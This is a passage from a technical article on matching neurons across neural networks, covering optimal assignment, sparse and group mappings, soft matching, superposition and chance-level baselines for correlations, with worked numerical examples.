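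A complete pairing uses exactly one entry from each row and one from each column. Subtracting 0.10 from every entry in a row therefore lowers the total of every complete pairing by 0.10, so the pairing with the lowest total stays the same. The algorithm keeps adjusting rows and columns in this way, without letting any entry go negative, until some complete pairing consists entirely of zeros. Since no entry is negative, no other pairing can have a lower total.

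For the example, the steps are:

1. Subtract the smallest cost in each row from that row. The zeros now mark the best matches, so A1 and A2 both have a zero under B1, and A3 has one under B2.
2. Subtract the smallest cost in each column from that column. This only changes B3, whose smallest cost is 0.05. The costs are now:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| A2 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
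| A3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

3. Look for three zeros in different rows and columns. There are none, because the only zeros of A1 and A2 are both under B1.
4. Subtract 0.10 from the rows of A1 and A2, and add 0.10 to the column of B1. Nothing becomes negative, and A1 gets a new zero under B2.
5. Look again. A1–B2, A2–B1 and A3–B3 are all zero now, so this is the optimal assignment.

The 0.10 in step 4 is the similarity lost by moving A1 from B1 to its second-best match. Moving A2 instead would lose 0.55, so the algorithm resolves the collision by moving A1. In a larger matrix, moving one neuron can displace another, which displaces a third, and the algorithm finds the chain of moves that loses the least total similarity.

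The same fact about rows and columns means that some corrections don't affect the assignment. One way to correct for hubs, which are neurons close to everything, is to lower all their similarities. *CHORUS* notes that this kind of correction leaves the Hungarian result unchanged, though it can change which items are mutual nearest neighbours.

The Hungarian algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the layer's width. Uriot and Izzo estimate the total number of steps to be on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ for $n$ inputs and $p$ neurons, with $np^2$ for the correlations and $p^3$ for the assignment. The assignment takes about a million steps for a layer of 96 neurons, 70 billion for one of 4,096, and $10^{15}$ for all 98,304 neurons of GPT2-medium. When there are many more inputs than neurons, computing the correlations still takes more steps. Memory can be a bigger obstacle than running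 time, because the Hungarian algorithm may need any entry in the similarity table again. Best match and mutual nearest neighbours need only the largest entry in each row and column, so a program can compute the table in blocks and discard each block after use.

Li and colleagues name a different algorithm, Hopcroft–Karp, for their one-to-one matching, which looks like a slip. Hopcroft–Karp finds the largest set of allowed pairs that don't share a neuron, without considering how similar the paired neurons are. In a full correlation matrix every pair is allowed, so it could return the worst pairing in the example, with its total of 0.50. The paper describes its matching as the one that maximizes the summed correlation, which requires the Hungarian algorithm or another method that uses the correlation values.

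### What the optimal assignment gets wrong

The optimal assignment assumes that every neuron has a counterpart and that no two neurons share one. It pairs A3 with B3, at a similarity of 0.35, because both are left over. A reader who sees only the list of pairs can't tell such a pair from a real match, so the list has to include the similarities.

Optimal assignment maximizes total similarity, so it can break up a very good pair. Suppose A1 and B1 have a similarity of 0.95, A1–B2 and A2–B1 each have 0.60, and A2–B2 has 0.10. Keeping A1 with B1 gives a total of 1.05, while pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.20, so the optimal assignment gives up a nearly perfect match to make two mediocre ones. If a pair counts as a match when its similarity is above 0.5, this raises the match fraction from one half to 1.

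The highest total similarity also doesn't guarantee the most matches. If we lower the two 0.60s to 0.51, the crossed total falls to 1.02 and the assignment keeps A1 with B1. Only one pair then passes the 0.5 threshold, even though the crossed pairing would give two. Hopcroft–Karp would find those two if we allowed it only pairs above 0.5. So "the best one-to-one match fraction" can mean either the fraction matched in the pairing with the highest total similarity or the largest fraction that any one-to-one pairing can match, and the two can differ.

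When two layers differ in width, one-to-one matching leaves some neurons in the wider layer without a partner. Kutomanov describes padding the narrower layer with dummy neurons that have a very high penalty for matching. If one layer has 1,000 neurons and the other has 4,000, at most a quarter of the wider layer can match, however similar the two networks are. Soft matching avoids this limit by splitting a neuron's weight over several partners.

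Dummies can also let a neuron go unmatched when it has no good partner. If each neuron in A has its own dummy with a similarity of 0.5, A3 pairs with its dummy instead of B3. In the example with the broken pair, keeping A1 with B1 and pairing A2 with its dummy gives a total similarity of 1.45, compared with 1.20 for the crossed pairing, so A1 and B1 stay matched.

### How much the rules differ in practice

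In 2015, Li and colleagues applied best match and one-to-one assignment to the same two networks and compared each neuron's correlation under both. For most neurons, especially those with high correlations, the two rules chose the same partner. Where they chose differently, the one-to-one partner was often much less correlated with the neuron.

This pattern led Li and colleagues to hypothesize that networks can use different numbers of neurons for the same feature. They didn't test this directly, but the size of the drop supports it. If a neuron had several candidates with correlations around 0.3, losing its first choice would barely lower its score. A large drop means that it had one good candidate, which the assignment gave to another neuron. A neuron that scores 0.8 under best match and 0.1 under one-to-one assignment therefore has a counterpart that it must share, while one that scores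 0.3 under both probably has none.

Under best match, correlations in conv1 ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1, so even the less strict rule left some neurons without a close partner. Under both rules, the networks were on average most alike in conv1 and least alike in conv4. The choice of rule changed the scores of individual neurons more than it changed this pattern.

A much larger comparison found almost no difference between the Hungarian algorithm and best match, though it didn't use neurons. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) summarized each of 162 image models by 50 dimensions, partly because individual neurons have no natural correspondence across models. Each dimension gives every one of 22,248 photographs a non-negative number, and together the dimensions reproduce which photographs the model treats as similar.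 Mahner and colleagues paired the dimensions of every two models with the Hungarian algorithm, then repeated the analysis with best match, which they call greedy.

Under best match, 43% of the dimensions were never selected as a partner, which is not far above the roughly 36% expected if 50 dimensions were each assigned a random partner from 50 candidates. The two rules still ranked the 8,100 dimensions almost identically by how consistently they recur across models, with a rank correlation of 0.978. Best match raised the scores by 0.012 on average, or about 6% of the average score of 0.196, and no model gained much more than the others.

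This is good evidence that the choice between these two rules doesn't matter much for an average over many models, but it is weaker evidence about neurons. A layer with thousands of neurons can contain many near-duplicates, while a set of 50 dimensions chosen to summarize a whole model probably doesn't. An average can also hide small changes in similarity that move neurons across the threshold and so change the match fraction.

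It is hard to tell which rule is more accurate for neurons, because nobody knows the true partners. *CHORUS* could measure accuracy on its brain data. In the stage that links a new person's data to a wider population's, the Hungarian algorithm kept 200 pairs, about 73% of them correct. Mutual nearest neighbours, the stricter rule, kept about 134 pairs, 78% of them correct. It found over a quarter fewer correct pairs, and its accuracy was less than five percentage points higher. The stricter rule may compare better on neurons, since many of them may have no true partner and a complete assignment would pair them anyway.

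The meaning of a count of pairs also depends on the pairing rule. Uriot and Izzo trained 400 networks, each with 512 hidden neurons, to recognize handwritten digits, and grouped them into 200 pairs. In each pair of networks, they found an average of 203 neuron pairs with a correlation of at least 0.7. These pairs cover 40% of the layer if no neuron appears twice, and less if some neurons appear in several pairs.

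### Pairing more than two networks

When three networks are matched two at a time, the pairings can contradict one another. Neuron A1 may be paired with B1, and B1 with C1, while C1 is paired with A2. This can happen because correlation isn't transitive. If A1 and B1 have a correlation of 0.7, and so do B1 and C1, the correlation between A1 and C1 can be anywhere from −0.02 to 1. If both correlations are 0.9, the correlation between A1 and C1 is at least 0.62.

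*Rosetta Neurons* kept a neuron from the image generator only if it had a partner in every recognizer, and didn't require those partners to match each other. Similarly, when two comparisons share a model, Dravid and colleagues keep only the neurons of that model that matched in both. Each added network makes the test stricter, so a count of neurons shared by three models isn't comparable with a count for two.

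Crisostomi measured the contradictions with Git Re-Basin, which matches neurons by their weights. Crisostomi reordered network A's neurons to match B, then C, then the original A. Consistent pairings would have restored the original order, but the weights ended up at a distance of about 41 from where they had started.

Crisostomi's solution is to give every network a single ordering relative to a common reference. If $P^A$ and $P^B$ are the matrices that reorder the reference to match A and B, the pairing between A and B is $P^A (P^B)^\top$. Going round the loop then gives

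$$P^A (P^B)^\top P^B (P^C)^\top P^C (P^A)^\top = I,$$

where $I$ is the matrix that leaves the order alone, and the measured distance falls to zero. The cost is that the pairing between A and B now has to suit C as well, so it may not be the best one for A and B alone.

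## What if a neuron's counterpart is a group of neurons?

One-to-one rules leave a neuron unmatched, or give it a poor partner, even when several neurons in the other network together reproduce its activations. Suppose cats appear in 10% of images and dogs in another 10%, never together. Neuron A1 in one network has activation 1 on images of either animal. In the other network, B1 has activation 1 only on cats and B2 only on dogs. All three have activation 0 on other images. A1 has a correlation of 0.67 with each of B1 and B2, but their sum equals A1 on every image.

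### Predicting a neuron from a few others

In 2015, Li and colleagues found that 92% of conv4 neurons had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. To test whether small groups of neurons would match better, they predicted each neuron in network B as a weighted sum of the neurons in the same layer of network A. A one-to-one pairing is the special case in which each neuron in B has one weight of 1 and the rest are 0.

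Let $a(x)$ and $b(x)$ be the activations of the two layers on input $x$, and let $W$ be the table of weights. Li and colleagues trained $W$ to minimize

$$\sum_x \lVert b(x) - W a(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |W_{ij}|.$$

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Statisticians call this combination the LASSO. Li and colleagues standardized every neuron first, because otherwise the few neurons with very large activations would have dominated the error.

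The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero. Suppose a predictor in A has a correlation of $r$ with the target neuron and no correlation with the other predictors. As its weight starts to grow from zero, half the mean squared error over the inputs falls at a rate of $r$, while the penalty rises at a rate of $\lambda$. When $r$ is smaller than $\lambda$, the penalty rises faster than the error falls, so the weight stays at zero. Otherwise it grows to $r - \lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.2$, a predictor with a correlation of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.6, and one with a correlation of 0.15 gets a weight of zero. A similar penalty on squared weights would shrink both weights (to 0.67 and 0.125) but remove neither, because the penalty on a tiny weight would be almost zero.

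Li and colleagues report these average prediction errors:

| Layer | No penalty | λ = 10⁻⁴ | λ = 10⁻³ | λ = 10⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.170 | 0.162 | 0.172 | 0.517 |
| conv2 | 0.372 | 0.337 | 0.392 | 0.514 |
| conv3 | 0.434 | 0.383 | 0.462 | 0.496 |
| conv4 | 0.478 | 0.423 | 0.477 | 0.488 |
| conv5 | 0.484 | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.477 |

With the strongest penalty, the error is close to 0.5 in every layer, probably because almost all the weights are zero, so an error near 0.5 means that the map predicts almost nothing. Conv1's error is much lower and barely changes between no penalty (0.170) and a penalty of 10⁻³ (0.172), although the penalty removes most of the weights. Li and colleagues chose a slightly stronger penalty for conv1, 10⁻²·⁶, which left an average of 4.7 predictors per neuron out of 96 and raised the error to 0.235. For conv2 they used 10⁻³, which left 2.5 predictors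 out of 256. Conv2's error is 0.392, so its count may be lower only because few neurons in A helped at all, not because conv2 is closer to a one-to-one match.

From conv3 up, the map predicted poorly even without a penalty. Li and colleagues said they didn't fully understand why and left these layers out of the rest of the analysis. Incomplete training is probably part of the reason. A map without a penalty can have any weights that a penalized map can, so its best fit to the same data can't be worse. But in the table it does worse than the map with a penalty of 10⁻⁴ in all five layers, which suggests that training stopped before it reached the best weights. The errors for conv3 to conv5 are therefore weak evidence that deeper layers have little in common.

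The number of predictors also doesn't measure the size of a group, because ten near-copies of a face detector could show up as one predictor. If A1 and A2 have identical activations, the weights (0.6, 0), (0, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.3) give the same predictions and the same penalty, so they are equally good under the objective. If they are only near-copies, tiny differences between them can determine which one gets the weight. Suppose A1 has a correlation of 0.91 with the target, A2 has 0.90, and the two have 0.99 with each other. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the best weights are 0.81 for A1 and zero for A2, and a different sample of images could reverse their roles.

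### Clustering neurons from both networks

Li and colleagues also looked for whole groups, using two methods, the first of which was hierarchical clustering. For conv1, they made a table with a row and a column for each of the 192 neurons in the two networks combined. Each entry is the mapping weight between two neurons, or zero if both are in the same network. The algorithm merges the two neurons with the largest weight into a cluster, whose weight to any other neuron or cluster is the average over its members. It repeats this with the remaining neurons and clusters until only one cluster is left.

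Most of the smallest clusters contained one neuron from each network. This is not very informative, because the zeros in the table allow positive weights only between neurons from different networks. The larger clusters are more informative, and Li and colleagues show two with four neurons from each network. But these clusters depend on the LASSO's arbitrary choices. In the example with near-copies, A2 would have no link to the neuron it resembles.

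Spectral clustering avoids this problem by using correlations, including those between neurons in the same network. Li and colleagues dropped the weak ones (below 0.2 in one analysis) and treated the rest as links of strength $w_{jk}$ between neurons $j$ and $k$. They then formed the matrix $L = D - W$, where $W$ now holds the link strengths and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each neuron's total link strength. If we give every neuron a number $v_j$, then

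$$v^\top L v = \sum_{j<k} w_{jk}\,(v_j - v_k)^2,$$

which is small only when strongly linked neurons have similar numbers. The eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues are the sets of numbers that do this best. Using $k$ of them gives each neuron $k$ coordinates, and a standard algorithm, k-means, then groups neurons whose coordinates are close. Li and colleagues set $k$ to 40 for conv1 and 100 for the other convolutional layers.

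One group in conv2 had four neurons from the first network (89, 90, 134 and 226) and three from the second (2, 39 and 83). The images that activated them most showed green objects. Li and colleagues had hypothesized this kind of mismatch in number for neurons that respond to human faces. The evidence is only suggestive, because k-means returns as many groups as the user asks for, whether or not the data contain them, and the researchers judged what the groups had in common by looking at pictures.

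### Sets of neurons that span the same space

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, considered these methods somewhat heuristic and proposed an exact definition of a match between groups. Because the next layer receives only weighted sums of activations, they compare groups by their span, the set of all weighted sums of the neurons' activation vectors. If group $X$ in one network and group $Y$ in the other have the same span, the next layer could get the same information from either.

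Real groups never agree exactly, so the definition allows an error $\varepsilon$. $X$ and $Y$ match if every neuron $x$ in $X$, with activation vector $z_x$, satisfies

$$\mathrm{dist}(z_x, \mathrm{span}(Y)) \le \varepsilon\,|z_x|,$$

and every neuron in $Y$ satisfies the same condition with respect to $X$. In other words, $\varepsilon$ is the share of a vector's length that the other group may fail to reproduce.

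An example from Wang and colleagues has two inputs and two neurons in each network. Neurons $x_1$ and $x_2$ have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and $y_1$ and $y_2$ have (1, 0) and (1, 1). Neuron $x_1$ matches $y_1$. On their own, $x_2$ and $y_2$ don't match, but the two full layers do, because $x_2 = y_2 - y_1$ and $y_2 = x_1 + x_2$.

Combining two matches always gives another match, so there is a single largest one, the maximum match. Wang and colleagues find it by starting with all the neurons in both layers and removing any that the remaining neurons in the other layer can't reproduce within $\varepsilon$. Each removal can make another neuron impossible to reproduce, so the algorithm repeats until no more neurons need to be removed. A simple match is one that isn't a combination of smaller matches. The example has two simple matches, $x_1$ with $y_1$ and the full layers. If most simple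 matches are small, the networks correspond neuron by neuron or in small groups, but if all are large, the networks share information only at the level of whole populations.

Wang and colleagues trained five networks in each experiment, using VGG and ResNet, two families of convolutional image classifiers. The training images came from ImageNet or from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. For every layer, they measured the share of neurons that belonged to the maximum match:

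- In most convolutional layers the share was very low, and in deep networks it was almost zero.
- It was higher near the input, which Wang and colleagues put down to the networks receiving the same images and to early filters having few weights.
- It was sometimes high near the output too, presumably because accurate networks have to give the same answers. VGG16 on ImageNet, whose accuracy was relatively low, showed no such rise.

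Even where the maximum match was large, few simple matches had a small number of neurons. Wang and colleagues concluded that almost no single neuron or small set of neurons has a counterpart in the other network.

This is hard to reconcile with the nearly perfect pairs that Li and colleagues found in conv1, but the definition of a match is much stricter than a correlation threshold. If we subtract the means from the activations, a counterpart with correlation $\rho$ leaves a share $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ of the neuron's length unexplained, which is 0.87 for a correlation of 0.5 and still 0.44 for a correlation of 0.9. The repeated removals make the test even stricter, since removing one badly reproduced neuron can cause others to be removed. Two networks can therefore have a lot of similarity below the threshold and a maximum match near zero. Wang and colleagues left open whether the networks really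 differ or subspace matching is a poor measure.

### Soft matching

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, handle layers of unequal width by letting a neuron divide its weight among several partners. For layers of $N_A$ and $N_B$ neurons with correlations $\rho_{ij}$, the soft-matching score is

$$\max_{P} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\rho_{ij}$$

subject to

$$P_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j P_{ij} = \frac{1}{N_A}, \qquad \sum_i P_{ij} = \frac{1}{N_B}.$$

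Khosla and Williams compare this to shipping goods. Each neuron in A is a warehouse that must ship out $1/N_A$ of the stock, each neuron in B is a warehouse that must receive $1/N_B$ of it, and $P_{ij}$ is the amount shipped from neuron $i$ in A to neuron $j$ in B. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) interprets the score as the expected correlation of a pair of neurons drawn at random with the probabilities in $P$.

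Take a layer of two neurons and a layer of three, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

A1 and A2 each have 1/2 to give, and each neuron in B takes 1/3. A1 suits B1 better than A2 does, by 0.7, and A2 suits B3 better, also by 0.7. The best plan therefore fills B1 entirely from A1 and B3 entirely from A2. Each neuron in A then has 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 left, and both remainders go to B2:

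| | B1 | B2 | B3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/2 |
| A2 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Total | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The soft-matching score is 0.9/3 + 0.6/6 + 0.5/6 + 0.8/3 = 0.75. The average best-match correlation is 0.85 when we match from A to B and 0.77 when we match from B to A. Soft matching can't exceed either average, because it has to use every neuron in both layers.

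Khosla and Williams show why this matters with three made-up networks. X and Y have three neurons each, and no neuron in X resembles any in Y. Z has six neurons, which include copies of all those in X and Y. Best match gives Z a perfect score with both X and Y, even though X and Y score zero with each other, so a wide enough layer looks similar to everything. Soft matching gives X and Z a score of 0.5 in both directions. However, an average of 0.5 could also come from six mediocre matches instead of three perfect ones and three missing ones.

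If the two layers have the same width $N$, soft matching reduces to the optimal one-to-one assignment. Multiplying $P$ by $N$ then gives a table whose rows and columns all sum to 1. By a theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann, every such table is a weighted average of permutations, meaning tables with a single 1 in each row and column. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix} = 0.7\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 0.3\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

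When two layers have equal width, a soft matching is a weighted average of permutations. Its score is the same weighted average of their scores, so it can't be higher than the score of the best permutation. Splitting a neuron's weight among several counterparts therefore never improves the score, and soft matching can't fix the mismatch when one layer has six face detectors and the other has five.

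Soft matching takes on the order of $n^3 \log n$ steps for layers of $n$ neurons, slightly more than the Hungarian algorithm. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) extends the idea from neurons to layers by also splitting each layer's weight over several layers of the other network, so it can compare networks of different depths.

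### Maps with more freedom

One can also let the map mix neurons freely. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, compared three kinds of map on the same networks:

- A permutation only reorders neurons. For layers of unequal width, they used soft matching instead.
- A rotation, which may include reflections, replaces the neurons with mixtures but preserves all lengths and angles. Finding the best one is called the Procrustes problem.
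- A linear map can use any weights at all.

Let A1 and A2 be uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, and let B1 be $(A1 + A2)/\sqrt{2}$ and B2 be $(A1 - A2)/\sqrt{2}$. The best permutation gives a mean correlation of 0.71, while an orthogonal map reproduces B exactly. If B2 were $A1 + 0.5\,A2$ instead, B1 and B2 would be correlated, and only a general linear map could reproduce them.

Kapoor and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet and VGG networks that differed only in seed, on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They recorded one value per channel, from the centre of the image, and scored each map from one network to the other by the correlation between predicted and actual activations on held-out images. Linear maps scored modestly higher than rotations, which scored higher than permutations, and scores generally fell with depth. Depending on the network, permutations scored between 0.72 and 0.83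 in the best layer and between 0.20 and 0.29 in the worst. Vision transformers also showed little difference between linear maps and rotations.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that rotations capture most of what any linear map can. The gap between rotations and permutations is larger, which suggests that deeper layers share a good deal that one-to-one matching misses because the networks spread it over their neurons differently. This doesn't show that small groups of neurons correspond, because a rotation can mix every neuron in the layer. Sparse maps could test that, but Li and colleagues got usable ones only for conv1 and conv2.

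These results also help in interpreting the near-zero matches that Wang and colleagues found. Kapoor and colleagues say that alignment in deeper layers stays above 0.5, which must refer to the freer maps. A map that predicts a neuron with a correlation of 0.6 leaves 80% of the length of the neuron's activation vector unexplained. Kapoor and colleagues count that as substantial alignment, while Wang and colleagues would count it as no match for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.8.

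### What the extra freedom costs

If a layer in B is an invertible linear mixture of a layer in A, a linear map scores a perfect 1 even if no neuron in B resembles any neuron in A. A researcher who has labelled A1 as a detector of French text then still doesn't know which neuron in B to look at. A rotation has the same drawback. These scores measure whether the layers carry the same information, not whether their neurons match.

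The number of free parameters grows too. For a layer of 512 neurons, a rotation has 130,816 free parameters and a linear map has 262,144. A linear map fitted on only 1,000 inputs would explain about half the variance of pure noise on those inputs, so its scores mean little unless researchers compute them on new data, as Kapoor and colleagues did.

Even with new data, freer maps are worse at telling networks apart. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 image models trained on ImageNet, grouped into families by architecture and training method. It measured how well each score separates the families using $d'$, the average similarity within families minus the average similarity between them, divided by the typical spread of the similarities. $d'$ fell from 3.59 for soft matching to 2.96 for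 rotations and 2.09 for linear maps.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the families share. If a convolutional network and a transformer make the same information available in different forms, a linear map should score them as similar. Wu and colleagues leave this open, but their result does show that high scores from linear maps are less specific, since networks built and trained quite differently also get them.

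### When neurons mix features

Superposition limits group matching as well. Suppose two networks, A and B, each represent the same six independent features of equal variance with three neurons. A's neurons respond to features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6, while B's respond to 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 6 and 1. No neuron in A correlates above 0.5 with any neuron in B. A linear map from A to B does better, since B's first neuron shares one feature with each of A's first two. The correlation still reaches only 0.71, because three neurons can't represent six features separately.

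*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) considers the case where each neuron in A responds to a single feature and each neuron in B mixes $n$ features equally. The best correlations are then $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.58 for three features. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to linear regression and to RSA and CKA, two popular scores that compare layers by which inputs they represent similarly. If two networks compress the same $n$ features into $m$ neurons in unrelated random ways, their RSA and CKA scores are roughly $m/n$ when $m$ is much smaller than $n$, or about 0.1 for 1,000 features in 100 neurons. In simulations, pairs of networks with only some features in common could score higher than pairs with identical features, if the networks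 with identical features were more compressed.

Both studies try to undo the mixing with sparse autoencoders and then compare the dictionary entries instead of the neurons. This can work because only a few features are active at a time, so a method that looks for sparse explanations can recover more features than there are neurons. Longon and colleagues first tested it on toy networks that compressed 64 artificial features, each active 10% of the time, into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Networks with different seeds mixed their shared features in different ways, and almost every neuron's best match in the other network scored below 0.5 on its mixture of shared features. Replacing the neurons with dictionary entries raised the soft-matching score sharply for 16 and 32 neurons, bringing it close to 1 at 32, where both networks represented nearly all the features. With 8 neurons, the replacement lowered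 the score, possibly because the two networks had few features in common.

Longon and colleagues then compared image models trained on ImageNet with different seeds. In a vision transformer, the soft-matching score rose at both layers tested, and more at the deeper one. In ResNet50, it rose at the deeper layer but fell at the middle one. They suggest that the middle layer's features may be simple enough to need little disentangling, so the autoencoder's errors outweigh its benefits. That is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis consistent with either a rise or a fall in the score. They also acknowledge that the autoencoders might construct new representations instead of recovering the networks' own.

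Linear regression generally predicted one network's neurons better from the other network's dictionary entries than from the other network's neurons, as one would expect if a linear map can combine separated features into the target's neurons. Predicting dictionary entries from dictionary entries usually worked worse than predicting neurons from neurons, probably because the errors of the two autoencoders add up.

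## How similar would unrelated neurons look by chance?

To interpret a correlation between two neurons, we need to know how high it could be by chance if the neurons were unrelated. In the second section's example, one neuron had activations 0, 0, 1, 4, 0 and the other had 0, 2, 2, 6, 0, which gave a correlation of 0.94. If we put the second neuron's activations in random order, 12 of the 120 possible orders give 0.94 again, because any order that pairs the 6 with the 4 and a 2 with the 1 has the same correlation. An unrelated neuron with these activations therefore has a 10% chance of reaching a correlation of 0.94. If network B contains ten such neurons, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them does.

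Matching methods compare each neuron with thousands of candidates and keep the best match, so the resulting score is higher than the typical correlation between unrelated neurons, even when no candidate is a real counterpart.

### The chance maximum

Suppose a neuron in A has no counterpart in B, and we record both networks on $N$ independent inputs. The neuron's correlation with any one neuron in B then varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{N}$. With many inputs, and no few inputs that dominate, its distribution is close to normal. A normal variable lands more than $t$ standard deviations above its mean with a probability of at most $e^{-t^2/2}$. For $n$ candidates, the probability that at least one lands that high is at most the sum of the $n$ separate probabilities:

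$$P\!\left(\rho_{\max} > \frac{t}{\sqrt{N}}\right) \le n\,e^{-t^2/2}.$$

The right-hand side drops below 1 once $t$ exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, so the highest chance correlation is roughly

$$\rho_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{N}}.$$

For the 98,304 neurons of GPT2-medium, $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ is about 4.8, so the chance maximum is 0.048 with 10,000 inputs and 0.0005 with 100 million. These figures are slightly high because the best of 98,304 independent candidates averages about 4.4 standard deviations.

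The highest similarity expected by chance depends much more on the number of inputs than on the number of candidates. Quadrupling the number of inputs halves it, while going from 40,000 candidates to 2 million raises it by only 17%.

Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, derived a sharper formula, $\sqrt{1 - n^{-2/(N-2)}}$, which also works for small samples. With 20 inputs and 98,304 candidates, the simple formula gives an impossible 1.07 and Zhang's gives 0.85. The two formulas agree when $N$ is large. Zhang's formula holds for candidates with any distribution and any relation to each other, as long as the target neuron's activations are normally distributed and independent of the candidates' activations.

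Matching a neuron to a group raises the chance level further. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) studies the highest correlation that an unrelated variable can have with the best weighted sum of $s$ out of $n$ candidates. If the candidates are independent and the number of inputs $N$ is large, $N$ times the squared correlation behaves like the sum of the $s$ largest of $n$ squared normal variables. For 98,304 candidates and 10,000 inputs, the best single candidate reaches a correlation of about 0.045 and the best group of five about 0.095.

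In the genetics example that motivated Fan and colleagues, a LASSO picked 25 of 47,292 measurements of gene activity in 90 people, and a regression on those 25 gave predictions that correlated at 0.92 with the activity of the target gene. They argue that this correlation is impressive only if it exceeds what the best 25 of 47,292 unrelated measurements would give. By Zhang's formula, even the best single unrelated measurement would reach about 0.47. The sparse maps of the previous section need the same comparison, or a test on new data.

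### Sparse neurons

The formula fails badly for neurons that are usually silent. Suppose every neuron in both networks is active on 5 of 1,000 inputs, equally strongly each time, and no two neurons are related. If two of them happen to share one active input, their correlation is

$$\frac{0.001 - 0.005^2}{0.005 \times 0.995} \approx 0.20.$$

Each candidate has about a 2.5% chance of sharing at least one active input with the target. Among 1,000 candidates, about 25 should do so, and the probability that none do is less than one in a billion. One shared input is enough to exceed the formula's maximum of $\sqrt{2\ln 1000/1000}$, or 0.12, so practically every neuron would have a match above it. About 18% of neurons would have a candidate that shares two active inputs, for a correlation of 0.40.

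The standard deviation of the chance correlations is still about 0.03, as the formula gives, but their distribution is not normal. Nearly all pairs have a correlation of −0.005, and a few have one of 0.20. The normal approximation assumes that many inputs each contribute a little, but here an active neuron is 14 standard deviations above its mean, so a single input that happens to activate both neurons is enough to raise their correlation to 0.20.

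Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons are mostly inactive with occasional large activations, so the formula is least reliable for the neurons most likely to be counted as matches.

More inputs reduce the effect of coincidences only if they make the neurons active more often. A neuron active on 0.5% of 100 million independent tokens is active 500,000 times, so coincidences average out. If a neuron is active on only five tokens in the whole dataset, its similarity scores still depend on single coincidences.

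### Neighbouring tokens are not independent

$N$ in the formula is the number of independent inputs, but tokens from one text are not independent. A neuron that responds to French tends to stay active for a whole French text, so 500 tokens of that text provide little more evidence than one.

*A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* uses a formula for how much this matters. Let $r_A(k)$ be the correlation between a neuron's activation at one token and its activation $k$ tokens later, and $r_B(k)$ the same for the other neuron. For long sequences, the variance of the chance correlation is approximately

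$$\sigma^2 \approx \frac{1}{N}\Big(1 + 2\sum_{k\ge 1} r_A(k)\,r_B(k)\Big),$$

and the effective number of inputs is about $1/\sigma^2$. Because the formula multiplies the two neurons' values, dependence raises the variance only if both neurons are persistent. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, make the same point about brain scans, where successive measurements are strongly related.

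If both neurons have $r(k) = 0.9^k$, the variance is 9.5 times as large. The 10,000 tokens then count as about 1,050 independent ones, and the chance maximum for 98,304 candidates rises from 0.048 to 0.15. In the extreme case, both neurons keep the same activation throughout each text. If the 10,000 tokens come from 20 texts of 500 tokens each, there are only 20 independent inputs, and Zhang's formula gives a chance maximum of 0.85 for a normally distributed target.

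Sparse and persistent neurons are the hardest case, because unrelated ones can correlate strongly by chance even in a huge dataset. Suppose 100 million tokens are split into 100,000 texts of 1,000 tokens each, and every neuron is active throughout five random texts and silent elsewhere. Among 98,304 unrelated candidates, about 25 share one active text with the target, which gives each of them a correlation of 0.20 with it. The formula gives 0.0005, which is 400 times too low. Real neurons are rarely this extreme, but the example shows why researchers estimate the chance level from the activations themselves.

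### The shuffled baseline

The usual way to estimate chance similarity is to shuffle one network's inputs and match again. Row 1 of A's activations might then be compared with row 5,302 of B's. Every neuron in B has to follow the same new order. This removes the link between the two networks but preserves each neuron's activations, including their sparsity, and the relations among B's neurons.

The baseline also has to repeat the search for the best match. It should be the highest correlation between a neuron and any of the shuffled candidates, because the average correlation is about zero and subtracting it would change almost nothing. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) make this point about comparisons of whole layers in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score, which favours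 deeper models because they offer more pairs to choose from. Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the inputs, took the maximum over layer pairs each time, and used the results to set the zero point of the score.

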